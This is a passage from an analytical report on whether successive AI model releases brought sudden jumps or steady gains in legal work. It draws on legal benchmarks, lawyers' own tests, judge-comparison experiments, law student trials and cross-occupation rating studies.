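The framework helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 much less. The share of criteria it met rose from 82.8% to 90.2%, but the number of tasks it completed rose only from 148 to 150. This may be because, as Geng and Liu report, the largest improvements came on the tasks that agents had originally handled worst. A terrible memo that becomes a decent one meets many more criteria but still doesn't count as complete.

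These gains may not all carry over to a law firm. The framework contains 1,251 written procedures, the same as the number of tasks in the benchmark. Geng and Liu removed names, amounts and anything resembling an answer from the procedures, but they developed them on the same kinds of assignment they used for scoring. They also appear to work for a company, Tapntell, although they have published the code.

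A harness that helps one model can hurt another. Harvey ran the corporate law tasks from *APEX-Agents* in its own harness instead of Mercor's. Fable 5 scored 7.7% better and GPT-5.6 Sol 4.2% worse, while Kimi K3 rose from 58.8% to 67.5%. In *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, Stanford students Nguyen and Reilly concluded that the design of the harness mattered more than the training method, but that a harness built for Harvey's complex assignments didn't suit their much smaller model.

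Kimi K3 scored more than twice as high on Harvey's private assignments with one tester as with another, which used a different harness and different judges. Artificial Analysis gave it 26.7%. Harvey takes its scores for general models from Vals AI, where K3 must have completed only about 10%, because Tenet's 9-point gain over K3 almost doubled K3's score. Opus 4.8 did worse with Artificial Analysis than in Harvey's own run, so the gap isn't simply due to one tester being lenient. Anyone using K3 to date a breakthrough would have got very different answers from the two leaderboards.

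### Training a model for law

Further training on legal tasks changes the model but, as Tenet showed, doesn't require a new generation. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes training GLM-5.1, a freely available model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. After training, the share of criteria it met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, and the share of tasks it completed from 5.9% to 12.6%. Harvey used the same harness before and after, so the training caused the gain.

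The model mostly learned general habits rather than law. It learned to always produce a finished file, to stop rounding figures in its calculations, and to stop inventing items that weren't in the documents. Those three habits account for about 500 of the roughly 1,500 criteria that the original model had failed. In one task, a memo on a proposed acquisition, the original model wrote its own script to create a Word file, the script crashed, and the model met 6% of the criteria. The trained version used the document tool that came with the harness and met 80%.

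Tenet's results suggest the same thing. Tenet scored 36.8% on the hardest questions in data company Scale AI's test of professional reasoning, and the original Kimi K3 scored 36.0%, a difference Harvey calls statistically insignificant. On contract assignments, training added only 2 points to the share of tasks completed, far less than on the main benchmark.

The effects of training and the harness can also depend on each other. Harvey's due diligence test involves too many documents for one agent to read, so Harvey tried a harness in which a lead agent assigns parts of the data room to other agents. With that harness, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the criteria, slightly more than the 43.8% for the best standard setup. The lead agent tended to delegate too little, but after Harvey trained it in the new harness, the score rose to 60.1%.

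A model specialized in law doesn't necessarily beat a general one from the same company. Z.ai's GLM Legal answered 41.8% of the questions on Legal Research Bench, while the company's general models GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash answered 49.0% and 45.2%. The seven-question gap between GLM Legal and GLM 5.3 Flash is small enough to be chance. GLM Legal costs 5 cents per question, compared with $2.24 for GLM 5.3 and 24 cents for GLM 5.3 Flash.

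Cost was also a motive for Thomson Reuters, which launched a model called Thomson in August. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that the company started from Qwen, an open model. It spent $40 million on training. Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups* reports that the model lets the company avoid the high running costs of frontier models. Mitchell (2026), in *Thomson Reuters unveils in-house AI model for lawyers*, reports that Thomson beat GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the company's own tests and was competitive with Opus 4.8.

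Thomson Reuters's own use of the model is better evidence than those tests. The company made Thomson the default for extracting structured answers from large sets of documents, and says it chose that job because the accuracy standard is clear and measurable (Thomson Reuters, 2026). For other tasks, its legal assistant CoCounsel still uses outside frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026). The company would save money by using its own model everywhere, so it presumably doesn't yet think the model is good enough for the rest.

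### What the sellers say

LexisNexis, which sells legal research services, has tested successive models and reports, without giving scores, that a higher score on general benchmarks sometimes came with a smaller gain in legal work. It attributes much of the difference to the system around the model, and sells such a system under the name "legal harness".

Vals AI's results support the observation, since GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor on legal research. They fit the explanation less well. Vals AI gave both models the same tools, so the tools can't have caused the lower score. Some models are better or worse at legal research than you would expect from their general scores.

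Companies that own legal content have reason to emphasize its importance. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that in an earlier Vals AI study, legal products and general AI both beat lawyers on research accuracy, and legal products were better at citing sources. The three biggest legal research platforms didn't take part, so the study couldn't show how much their libraries add. Thomson Reuters' Alexander argues that good legal work takes "far more than access to a frontier model". His evidence is a test comparing CoCounsel with expert-written answers, but a test of the underlying model without Thomson Reuters' content would be more informative on this point.

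Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, gives the model more credit. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he says that drafting motions (formal requests to a court) "always required far too much context and precision" for earlier models, and that Claude Fable 5 has brought it within reach. Anthropic published the interview to promote Fable 5, and Thomson Reuters was still developing the feature. But Hron's company makes its money from content and tools, and he says elsewhere in the interview that these make Westlaw's answers reliable. His remark about motions goes against his company's commercial interest, which makes it one of the more credible statements that a particular release made a particular legal task possible.

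## Lawyers comparing and working with successive models

Lawyers can judge a new model without a benchmark by giving it a job the old one has already done. Legora did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and found the gains mentioned earlier, nearly 40% on one task and about 3% across all its tasks.

The 40% came from a tie-out, in which somebody checks every figure in a company's draft accounts against the trial balances (lists of ledger account balances), a schedule that combines the group's companies, and the previous year's accounts. Legora's agent went through 41 documents in one run that took minutes. It found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap in the note on revenue. It also got right every check that the previous model had got right, and completed about 50 more. Artificial Lawyer points out that the task involved numbers more than complex legal text.

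If the 40% refers to completed checks, the previous model completed about 125 and GPT-6 Astra about 175, which is a big gain on one task. But Legora would also get a 3% average if one task in 13 improved by 40% and the rest didn't improve. The real gains were surely more spread out, and some scores may have fallen. Still, someone could cite the task that improved by 40% to argue that the release was a step, or the average to argue that progress was gradual.

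The average comes from the Legora Benchmark for Agentic Reasoning (BAR), which Legora (2026) introduced in July. Legora selected the tasks from 5,161 private cases in 28 practice areas, which a legal professional had reviewed. Lawyers write a checklist for each case, and the score is the share of the checklist that the work satisfies, weighted by importance. Legora publishes scores only relative to the average of the models it tested, so the significance of a 3% gain depends on raw scores that readers can't see. If the starting score were 90%, a 3% gain would cut the missed share by about a quarter, which could noticeably increase the amount of finished work.

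Legora also tested the same model versions in May and July, before and after two months of changes to its harness. Every model improved, and scores rose by about 5% on average. Legora thinks AI companies' updates to these existing models were too small and uneven to explain the gain. So the harness work apparently helped Legora's average user more than the switch to GPT-6 Astra did.

Models' scores also differed more on Legora's long cases than on its short ones. Legora sorts its cases by how long they would take a senior associate: up to half a day, one to three days, or a week and more. In its chart, GPT-5.6 Sol appears to rank below its predecessor GPT-5.5 on short cases and above it on the longer ones. A lawyer who tried both on a quick review of a confidentiality agreement might reasonably have decided that the new model was worse.

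Companies launching a model choose which comparisons to put first. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a section headed "A step change in professional work". In its tables, the score on AutomationBench, a professional test, rises from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% for Astra, while the score on a broad index from Artificial Analysis rises from 60.9 to 61.2. The legal evidence on the page is a testimonial from Harvey's Niko Grupen, who praises Astra for noticing unsupported assumptions and turning gaps in the documents into drafting positions. These observations are specific and would matter to a lawyer, but the testimonial includes no task count and no information on whether the reviewers knew which model's work they were reading.

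### Lawyers who repeated their own tests

SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the US Supreme Court, quizzed ChatGPT about the Court soon after the chatbot's launch and repeated the questions two years later. The original model got 42% right and o1 got 90%, according to The Tech-Savvy Lawyer's *ChatGPT and the Supreme Court*. The original model confused the Court's original jurisdiction (cases that start there) with its appellate jurisdiction (cases that come up from lower courts). The newer model correctly listed every category of original jurisdiction and gave examples, including a little-known 1892 dispute between the United States and Texas.

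That is a large improvement, but GPT-4 came out between the two rounds and wasn't tested, so the results don't show how much of the gain came with each release. SCOTUSblog had also published its account of the first round, including the mistakes, and later models may have trained on it. The questions are closer to a quiz than to legal work.

Linklaters, a London law firm, set a harder test with questions on English law and marked each answer out of ten for substance, accurate citations and clarity. In October 2023 it tested GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard. Bard did best with 4.4, but all four were often wrong and sometimes cited fictional sources. In the next round, Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0 and o1 scored 6.4, mostly because their substance and citations were better (Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*). Linklaters called the improvement significant but still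 recommended against using either model for English law advice without expert supervision.

A firm's instructions to its lawyers can also show how it compares successive models. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the American firm Debevoise & Plimpton updated its guide to choosing a model. *Which OpenAI Model for Legal Work?* (2025) recommends GPT-5 Thinking for complex legal analysis and multi-step arguments, and advises lawyers to use it "in similar ways to o3". It likewise replaces o3-pro with GPT-5 Pro. The firm treated the new models as replacements for the same work, though it wrote the guide within weeks of the release and may not yet have found new uses.

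### Unikowsky's experiments with Claude

Adam Unikowsky, a partner at the law firm Jenner & Block who has argued before the Supreme Court thirteen times, has published the best-known experiments by a practicing lawyer. In June 2024 he took every case the Court had decided on the merits that term, gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs, and asked it to decide each one. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes his conclusion that the results were "otherworldly" and that Claude could serve as a justice "right now".

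Claude agreed with the Court in 27 of 37 cases, by Unikowsky's count. The Court reverses the lower court in roughly 70% of the cases it hears, so somebody who always guessed "reverse" would agree with it about as often. Unikowsky's better reason for enthusiasm was that he found Claude's reasoning persuasive, often even when it disagreed with the Court. But this is one expert's impression, and he knew the answers came from Claude.

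A later essay used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to analyze the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to face the witnesses against them. Justice Elena Kagan praised Claude's analysis at a judicial conference, according to Xira.

In July 2025 Unikowsky moved on to oral argument. He gave Claude Opus 4 a few tips, along with the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued the previous October. He had it answer the questions the justices had asked him, and used voice software to produce a recording that sounded like him. Bloomberg Law's *Can AI Argue a Supreme Court Case Better Than a Human Lawyer?* (2026) recounts that he compared Claude's answers with the ones he gave in court. Law360 quotes his verdict that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate" and his prediction that AI would soon surpass the best human advocates.

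Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, agree that the result was striking, but note that the audio needed substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. Missing the point is a serious fault in an advocate, whose main job in the courtroom is to address the judge's concerns. Unikowsky was also judging his own performance against Claude's. The transcript of the real argument had been public for about nine months, so Claude may have seen it in training.

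These essays cover three successive Claude models, but each model got a different task, so the essays can't show which one brought a jump. Unikowsky also already considered one model fit for the Supreme Court by June 2024, which left little room for a later one to seem much better.

### Models deciding cases

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have tested models against real judges in a more controlled way. In their first experiment, described in *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The model read the facts, the legal materials and summaries of earlier decisions, and then had to affirm or reverse the lower court. Posner and Saran varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded to precedent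 and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy and ignored precedent. Changing the prompt didn't make the model behave more like the judges.

Their next experiment compared several models on one problem. The decision-maker sits as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota, hears a lawsuit over a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska, and must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Wyoming has a fixed rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which here means the state where both parties live. The case has eight versions, which vary the court, the accident site, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant is presented as more sympathetic.

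The table shows how often each decision-maker followed the law, according to *AI jako soudce*, an article about the study in the Czech magazine Computertrends. The table also gives each model's release date and marks the reasoning models.

| Decision-maker | Released | Reasoning model | Followed the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61 federal judges | | | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | No | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | No | 50% |
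| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | No | 75% |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | Yes | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Yes | 92% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Yes | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Yes | 100% |

All four reasoning models beat all three of the others. OpenAI's models went from about 50% with GPT-4.1 to a perfect score with GPT-5 four months later, but o4-mini, which came out the same week as GPT-4.1, already did much better than GPT-4.1. Google's models gained only 8 points between generations. This fits the earlier evidence from exams, where reasoning models looked like the most plausible cause of any jump after GPT-4.

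A score of 50% can also be a misleading starting point. In this problem, the accident happens in one state and the parties live in the other. A model that always applied the law of the accident site would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one, and so score 50%. If GPT-4.1 did that, learning one more rule would have given it a perfect score, which would look like a huge leap.

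A score of 100% does not necessarily mean better judging. The study counts any departure from the law as an error, but Posner and Saran acknowledge, in a passage quoted by commenters on Hacker News, that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. One commenter objects that federal judges leave technical questions like this to their clerks, and another wonders whether GPT-5 had seen the original experiment in its training data. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes a flaw in the design. The fixed rule and the flexible standard also point to different states' law, so the experiment can't show whether judges resisted the type of doctrine or disliked its result.

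Posner is wary of treating the models' consistency as a victory. In a lecture in April 2026, he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). The newer models are clearly better at finding and applying the stated rule. That helps a lawyer who wants research on which state's law applies, but it doesn't show that the models are closer to replacing a judge. The test also can't measure further progress, because two models already have the maximum score.

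Comparisons with judges' sentences have a similar difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 sentencing study, reports that every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. Individual judges vary a lot, so a model that has learned what a typical sentence looks like will be near the average. Since all the models beat the judges on this measure, it can't separate a strong model from a weak one.

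Writing a judgment is much harder than choosing an outcome. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears disputes over public contracts. They got between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Giving GPT-4.1 access to legal sources raised its score to as much as 88.4%. On the written judgment, experienced members of the body and judges gave GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. The multiple-choice scores did not predict how poor the written work would be, or that Bielik's would be so much worse. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and rerunning the written part on them would be a good test of whether drafting improved sharply.

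### Trials with law students

A side-by-side test compares the output of two models, while a randomized trial measures whether people do better work with AI than without it. Random assignment keeps stronger or more motivated students from all ending up in the AI group.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first such trial in law with GPT-4 and published it in 2023 as *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Sixty law students wrote a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client, some of them with GPT-4 and some without. Graders marked the work without knowing which students had used AI. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, and where it helped, it helped the weakest students most. It saved time on every task, from about 12% on the memo to about 32% on the contract.

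Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues ran a similar study with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They had 127 upper-level law students complete six tasks using o1-preview (an early version of o1), Vincent AI (a legal research product that looks up sources before it answers), or no AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity, which combines quality and speed, rose on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent.

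The two trials differ most clearly in quality. If quality had stayed the same, the time savings with GPT-4 would amount to productivity gains of roughly 14% to 47%. The gains in the later trial are mostly larger, but they reflect better work as well as faster work. At the low end, a gain of 34% with no change in quality would mean spending about 25% less time, which is no more than GPT-4 saved on contracts.

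Vincent achieved gains similar to the reasoning model's by adding legal sources. This supports the earlier point that tools can do as much as a new model, and it counts against the conclusion that AI began to improve legal work when reasoning models arrived. The trials also used different tasks and different students, and the students in the later trial had probably had more practice with AI. Schwarcz and colleagues didn't include a group using GPT-4, which could have shown how much of the improvement came from the newer tools.

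The two newer tools also differed in reliability. Students' work with o1-preview had deeper analysis but more invented material, while work with Vincent had about as much invented material as work done without AI. A supervising partner might therefore prefer the Vincent drafts, even where the o1-preview drafts were better argued.

### Lawyers as the yardstick

Lawyers' results on the same tasks provide a fixed standard for comparing models. In its first Legal AI Report, in February 2025, Vals AI tested products including Harvey, CoCounsel and Vincent on seven kinds of task and had lawyers do the same work. AI products beat the lawyers at extracting data from documents, answering questions about documents, summarizing, and analyzing transcripts. The best product matched the lawyers at putting events in order. The lawyers did better at redlining and at research in company filings.

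On questions about documents, Harvey scored 94.8% and the lawyers about 70%. On redlining, the lawyers scored about 80% and the best product 65%. By this measure, answering questions about a contract was already open to AI in early 2025 but marking up the same contract wasn't, so a single date for when law "opened" would have been wrong for one of the two tasks.

Vals AI let the companies choose which tasks to enter, so each could avoid those where its product was weak. It also tested each product only once. Rerunning the tasks on every new model and comparing the results with the same lawyers' answers would show when AI overtook the lawyers on redlining. That date is closer to what people mean by a profession opening than a rising score is. Vals AI's October 2025 report doesn't give the date because it tested legal research, where both legal products and general AI were more accurate than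 lawyers.

The Stanford study of contracts professors has the most careful blind comparison with human experts. Its sixteen professors judged nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, or about 150 to 200 each (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*).

Gemini 2.5 Pro won 75.9% of its comparisons with the instructors, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, won 74.8% (Salinas et al., 2026). Professors might have been rewarding length or polish, so Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of the answers, including length, structure, nuance and confidence of tone, to see how much of the preference these features could explain.

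Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so AI had reached this level well before the study came out in June 2026. The study tested no earlier generation, so it doesn't show when AI first reached this level or how well GPT-4 would have done.

### How many comparisons it takes

Lawyers find it hard to judge one another's work even when no AI is involved. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, call legal services "credence goods", meaning that buyers struggle to evaluate them even in hindsight. The outcome of a case depends on many small decisions, and other lawyers often can't tell which ones mattered. A lawyer who knows which of two memos came from the new model will find it easy to see improvement in the one she expects to be better.

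Blind comparisons fix that problem, and a lawyer doesn't need many if the gain is large. If she would prefer the new model's work in 75% of pairs, about 30 pairs would give her an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If she would prefer it in only 60%, she would need about 190. She can't distinguish these two cases by trying a single task on both models.

Showing a jump takes more work, because testers must show that one release brought a larger gain than the one before it. They would need about 150 pairs per release to distinguish a 75% preference from a 60% one, assuming the pairs are independent. The total, 300 pairs, is about a tenth of the number the Stanford professors judged. The same lawyers would have to judge three successive models on the same varied tasks, and the testers would have to choose those tasks before seeing any results. They would also have to run the oldest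 model while its developer still offers it, since developers usually withdraw models after a couple of years.

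## Worker and expert ratings across many occupations

Evidence from law alone can't settle whether professions open to AI one at a time, because that claim compares professions with one another. If it is right, ratings of AI work should jump in one occupation after one release and in another occupation after the next. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, used ratings from workers in 22 groups of occupations to examine how AI improves. The researchers found steady gains across most tasks, which they call a "rising tide", and little sign of "crashing waves", their term for abrupt gains on a narrow set of tasks. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that in a wave "a few people suddenly get knocked over", whereas in a tide the water rises around everyone.

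### How the MIT study worked

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a text-only model would cut a worker's time by more than 10%. GPT-5 then turned the tasks into concrete examples of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed for an answer. The results so far cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

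Each example went to five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. An American with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the example was realistic, rated the five answers from 1 to 9, and estimated how long the task would take a person. Nobody told the raters that AI had written the answers. The team discarded and replaced about 43% of the ratings it first collected because raters had failed attention checks, given implausible time estimates or shown other signs of carelessness. The final set had 60,845 ratings.

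A score of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. A 7 is minimally sufficient, an 8 is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

In one of the shortest tasks, a restaurant's payment system is down and a waiter must write three checks by hand for a table of five. Two of the checks share a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each should include $3. A poor answer charged $6 on each. In one of the longest tasks, which takes a person about a week, a training specialist must design a nine-month program to prepare a manufacturer's hourly and junior salaried employees for leadership.

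### Why the slope of the curve matters

Mertens and colleagues describe the chance of success with a logistic model, a standard S-shaped curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the chance that an answer is usable without edits, and T is the time the task takes a person. The left side is the log-odds of success, and the slope β is how much the log-odds change when the task becomes ten times longer. In the MIT ratings β is −0.27, so a tenfold increase in task length lowers a 60% chance of success by about 6.6 percentage points.

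The team contrasts this with results from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR fits the same kind of curve to over a hundred tasks that skilled people have also attempted, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures difficulty, not how long an AI works, since agents usually finish much faster than people. Mertens and colleagues put the slope on METR's data at −1.08, four times as steep as the slope on their own data.

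The gap is probably larger when the slopes are estimated the same way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which converts to about −2 per tenfold increase. METR fits each model separately, while the −1.08 probably comes from fitting all the models together, and mixing strong models with weak ones flattens the fitted curve. Fitting models separately made little difference to the MIT slopes. The table shows what each slope implies for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

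| Time the task takes a person | MIT ratings, slope −0.27 | METR tasks, slope −1.08 | METR tasks, slope −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% | 17% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% | 3% |

Suppose that a better model does as well on ten-hour tasks as the old one did on one-hour tasks. With a slope of −2, its success on ten-hour tasks rises from 17% to 60%, and the people who do that work notice a large change. With the MIT slope, the same improvement raises success from 53% to 60%, which they might not notice.

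How sudden the change feels also depends on how fast the length of task that models can manage grows, because the yearly gain in log-odds is the slope multiplied by that growth. METR estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024. At the faster rate and a slope of −2, success on tasks of a given length would rise from 10% to 90% in about two and a half years. At a slope of −1.08, it would take about four and a half. Frontier models in the MIT study gained about 0.41 in log-odds per year, and at that rate the same rise would take almost eleven years.

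Even METR's steep curve does not describe a profession opening with one model release. Four months of progress at a slope of −2 would raise a 50% success rate to about 65%. MIT FutureTech's announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), describes METR's finding as models going from almost never succeeding to almost always "in just a few years". That is a short part of a career, but longer than the gap between model releases.

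Success on a particular kind of task may still change abruptly. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third, and its results varied on the rest. Its 50% success rate near that length is therefore mostly an average of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. A lawyer who gives every new model the same kind of assignment could see failure turn to success in one release, while the average success rate for assignments of that length barely changed.

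### What changed between older and newer models

On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The share of failures halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. Progress was much faster on BigLaw Bench, where the share of missed credit fell by more than half in about a year.

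The study also gives a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that models can handle at a fixed success rate, which sounds faster than METR's four months. Mertens and colleagues warn against reading much into it. When success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, a small improvement in those rates can look like a large gain in the task length at which models succeed 60% of the time. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

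Newer models improved by about the same amount on short tasks and long ones. The slope of performance against task length was −0.27 for models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for models from 2025. By contrast, models with over 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by a wide margin on short tasks and a narrower one on long tasks.

The most relevant result for the claim that professions open in turn is a comparison of older and newer models within each job family, O*NET's term for a group of related occupations. Ratings improved by a similar amount in all but a few families. If professions had opened one by one between 2023 and 2025, a few families should have improved sharply while the others barely changed. That pattern does not appear at the level of whole families, though a family such as management is so broad that it could hide a jump in a single occupation.

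The study was less able to detect a jump from a single release. Its main trend line assumes steady improvement, so the evidence for steadiness comes from separate quarterly estimates, which fall close to the line but are less precise. Each estimate also covers several models, so a leap by one would be diluted by the others. The estimate for the third quarter of 2025 covers ten models, including GPT-5 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

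The trend also leaves out the two steps that people cite most often. It starts in the second quarter of 2024, more than a year after the release of GPT-4, which brought the clearest jump in bar exam results. It ends with models from August 2025, three months before the releases that Willison and Fowler credit with transforming programming. Mertens and colleagues did collect ratings for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so their data could be used to test for the earlier step.

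### Law in the MIT ratings

Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of the 22 job families, with 49.8% of answers usable without edits. Life, physical and social science had the next lowest, at 54.8%. Text tasks connected with installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0%. The legal family includes paralegals and judges as well as lawyers, and its tasks took a person ten hours on average.

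The legal figure comes from 600 ratings, about 1% of the total. Each rater judged five answers to one example, so there were only about 120 legal examples, and one strict or generous rater affected five scores. The five-point gap between law and the next family is probably real, but it could easily disappear in a second sample of the same size. The ratings are also too few to tell when legal work improved, since there are only about 15 for each of the 41 models.

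The slope for law was slightly positive, at +0.07, meaning that raters accepted answers to long tasks about as often as answers to short ones. Its standard error is 0.20, so the true slope could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and +0.5. That range includes the study's average slope, a flat line and a rise in success with task length, so it is unclear which pattern law follows. The range excludes slopes close to METR's, at least for legal tasks posed in this format.

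Law's low score may mean that models are worse at legal work, or that people with legal experience are harder to please. The study can't distinguish these explanations because people rated tasks from their own occupations. If the difference comes from the models, and law improves at the average rate, law is about one year of progress behind the average task and two years behind repair work. Models could then reach any given standard in one profession after another, about a year apart, without a sudden jump in any of them.

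Raters judged legal answers of at most 700 words, too few for the Crestview memo. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of all answers were under 600 words, so the limit seldom constrained them, and that if it did hurt long tasks, it should have made the curve steeper. But a limit can also flatten the curve by changing what a long task is. A week's work designing a training program becomes a one-page outline, and a rater who knows the limit can't expect more.

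The models also had no files, search tools or chance to ask questions, and the prompt contained every fact they needed. These conditions are more like a short legal question than one of Harvey's complete assignments. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so the study predates all the agents on the current legal leaderboards.

Thinking Aides' *Rising Tides*, a blog post that a self-described layperson drafted with AI help, raises two further objections to an earlier version of the study. First, someone still needs to check everything in a legal brief rated "minimally sufficient", which uses up the time the AI saved. Second, tired or charitable raters may have gone easier on answers to long tasks, which could explain some of the flatness. The first objection is sound, and Mertens accepts something close to it. He told Murray that a success rate doesn't mean a firm can or should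 automate that share of its tasks. The second is plausible, but the post offers no evidence for it, and Mertens and colleagues don't test for it.

The models were still far from reliable enough to work unchecked. In the period studied, even the best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. Frontier models are projected to succeed on 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030, but a failure rate of 3% to 12% would still trouble a firm that sent memos straight to clients.

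### Several generations on the same business questions

Another way to look for a jump is to give several generations of one developer's models the same questions. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, using 615 questions from 238 business school cases. A case describes a company's situation at length and asks the student to analyze it or recommend a decision. The team based the rubrics on the answers instructors expected. An AI model graded the responses, and the team checked its grading against human annotators on a subset of questions.

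Four OpenAI models answered all the questions. With partial credit, GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9%, GPT-4.1 80.7%, GPT-5 84.9% and GPT-5.4 87.2%. The share of answers that met every requirement rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4.

The biggest gain, 17 points of partial credit, came between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Those two models are at least a year apart, and Patel and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, which came out between them. The credit the models missed fell by 47% from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 22% in the four months to GPT-5, and by 15% in the seven months to GPT-5.4. Progress per month was therefore fastest around GPT-5, but not by enough to stand out as a step.

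All twelve disciplines with at least 15 questions gained more than ten points of partial credit. Scores rose by 29 points on numerical questions and by 21 on other questions, so better arithmetic doesn't explain all of the gain. Economics, accounting and finance started low and gained the most. Business ethics and strategy, where GPT-4 Turbo was already fairly strong, gained mainly in complete answers.

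Business and government relations, the discipline nearest to law, had the highest average score, at 95.0%. Two things could explain why it scored so high when law came last in the MIT study. One of its questions asks for a Supreme Court opinion on a patent settlement between a branded drug company and a generic manufacturer. The Court decided a case of exactly this kind in 2013, and a model that has read the opinion and the commentary on it has a large advantage. The rubrics also give credit for expected points and don't penalize invented ones, whereas a paralegal rating an answer for MIT would presumably mark it down for a fictitious citation.

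Anthropic's larger model did no better overall than its smaller one. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on partial credit and gave complete answers 50.9% of the time, compared with 88.4% and 49.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had concentrated on software engineering, and that this doesn't necessarily improve business analysis. The questions, like LegalBench's, are answered in one go, so they may also fail to test the strengths that gave Fable 5 its record on Harvey's assignments.

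### Which tasks newer models unlock

An average score can't show whether a new model solves problems the old one couldn't or just makes fewer mistakes on problems the old one could already solve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They compared three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT, from May 2025 to March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. A sixth benchmark, on hacking challenges, used data from ten models.

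Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as unlocked if the model solved it at least twice, so a single lucky success did not count. Later generations unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks. On four of them, the gains tended to be on the harder tasks, and this pattern was statistically significant on three: the hacking challenges, a test of command-line work and a set of very hard mathematics problems. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except the medical one.

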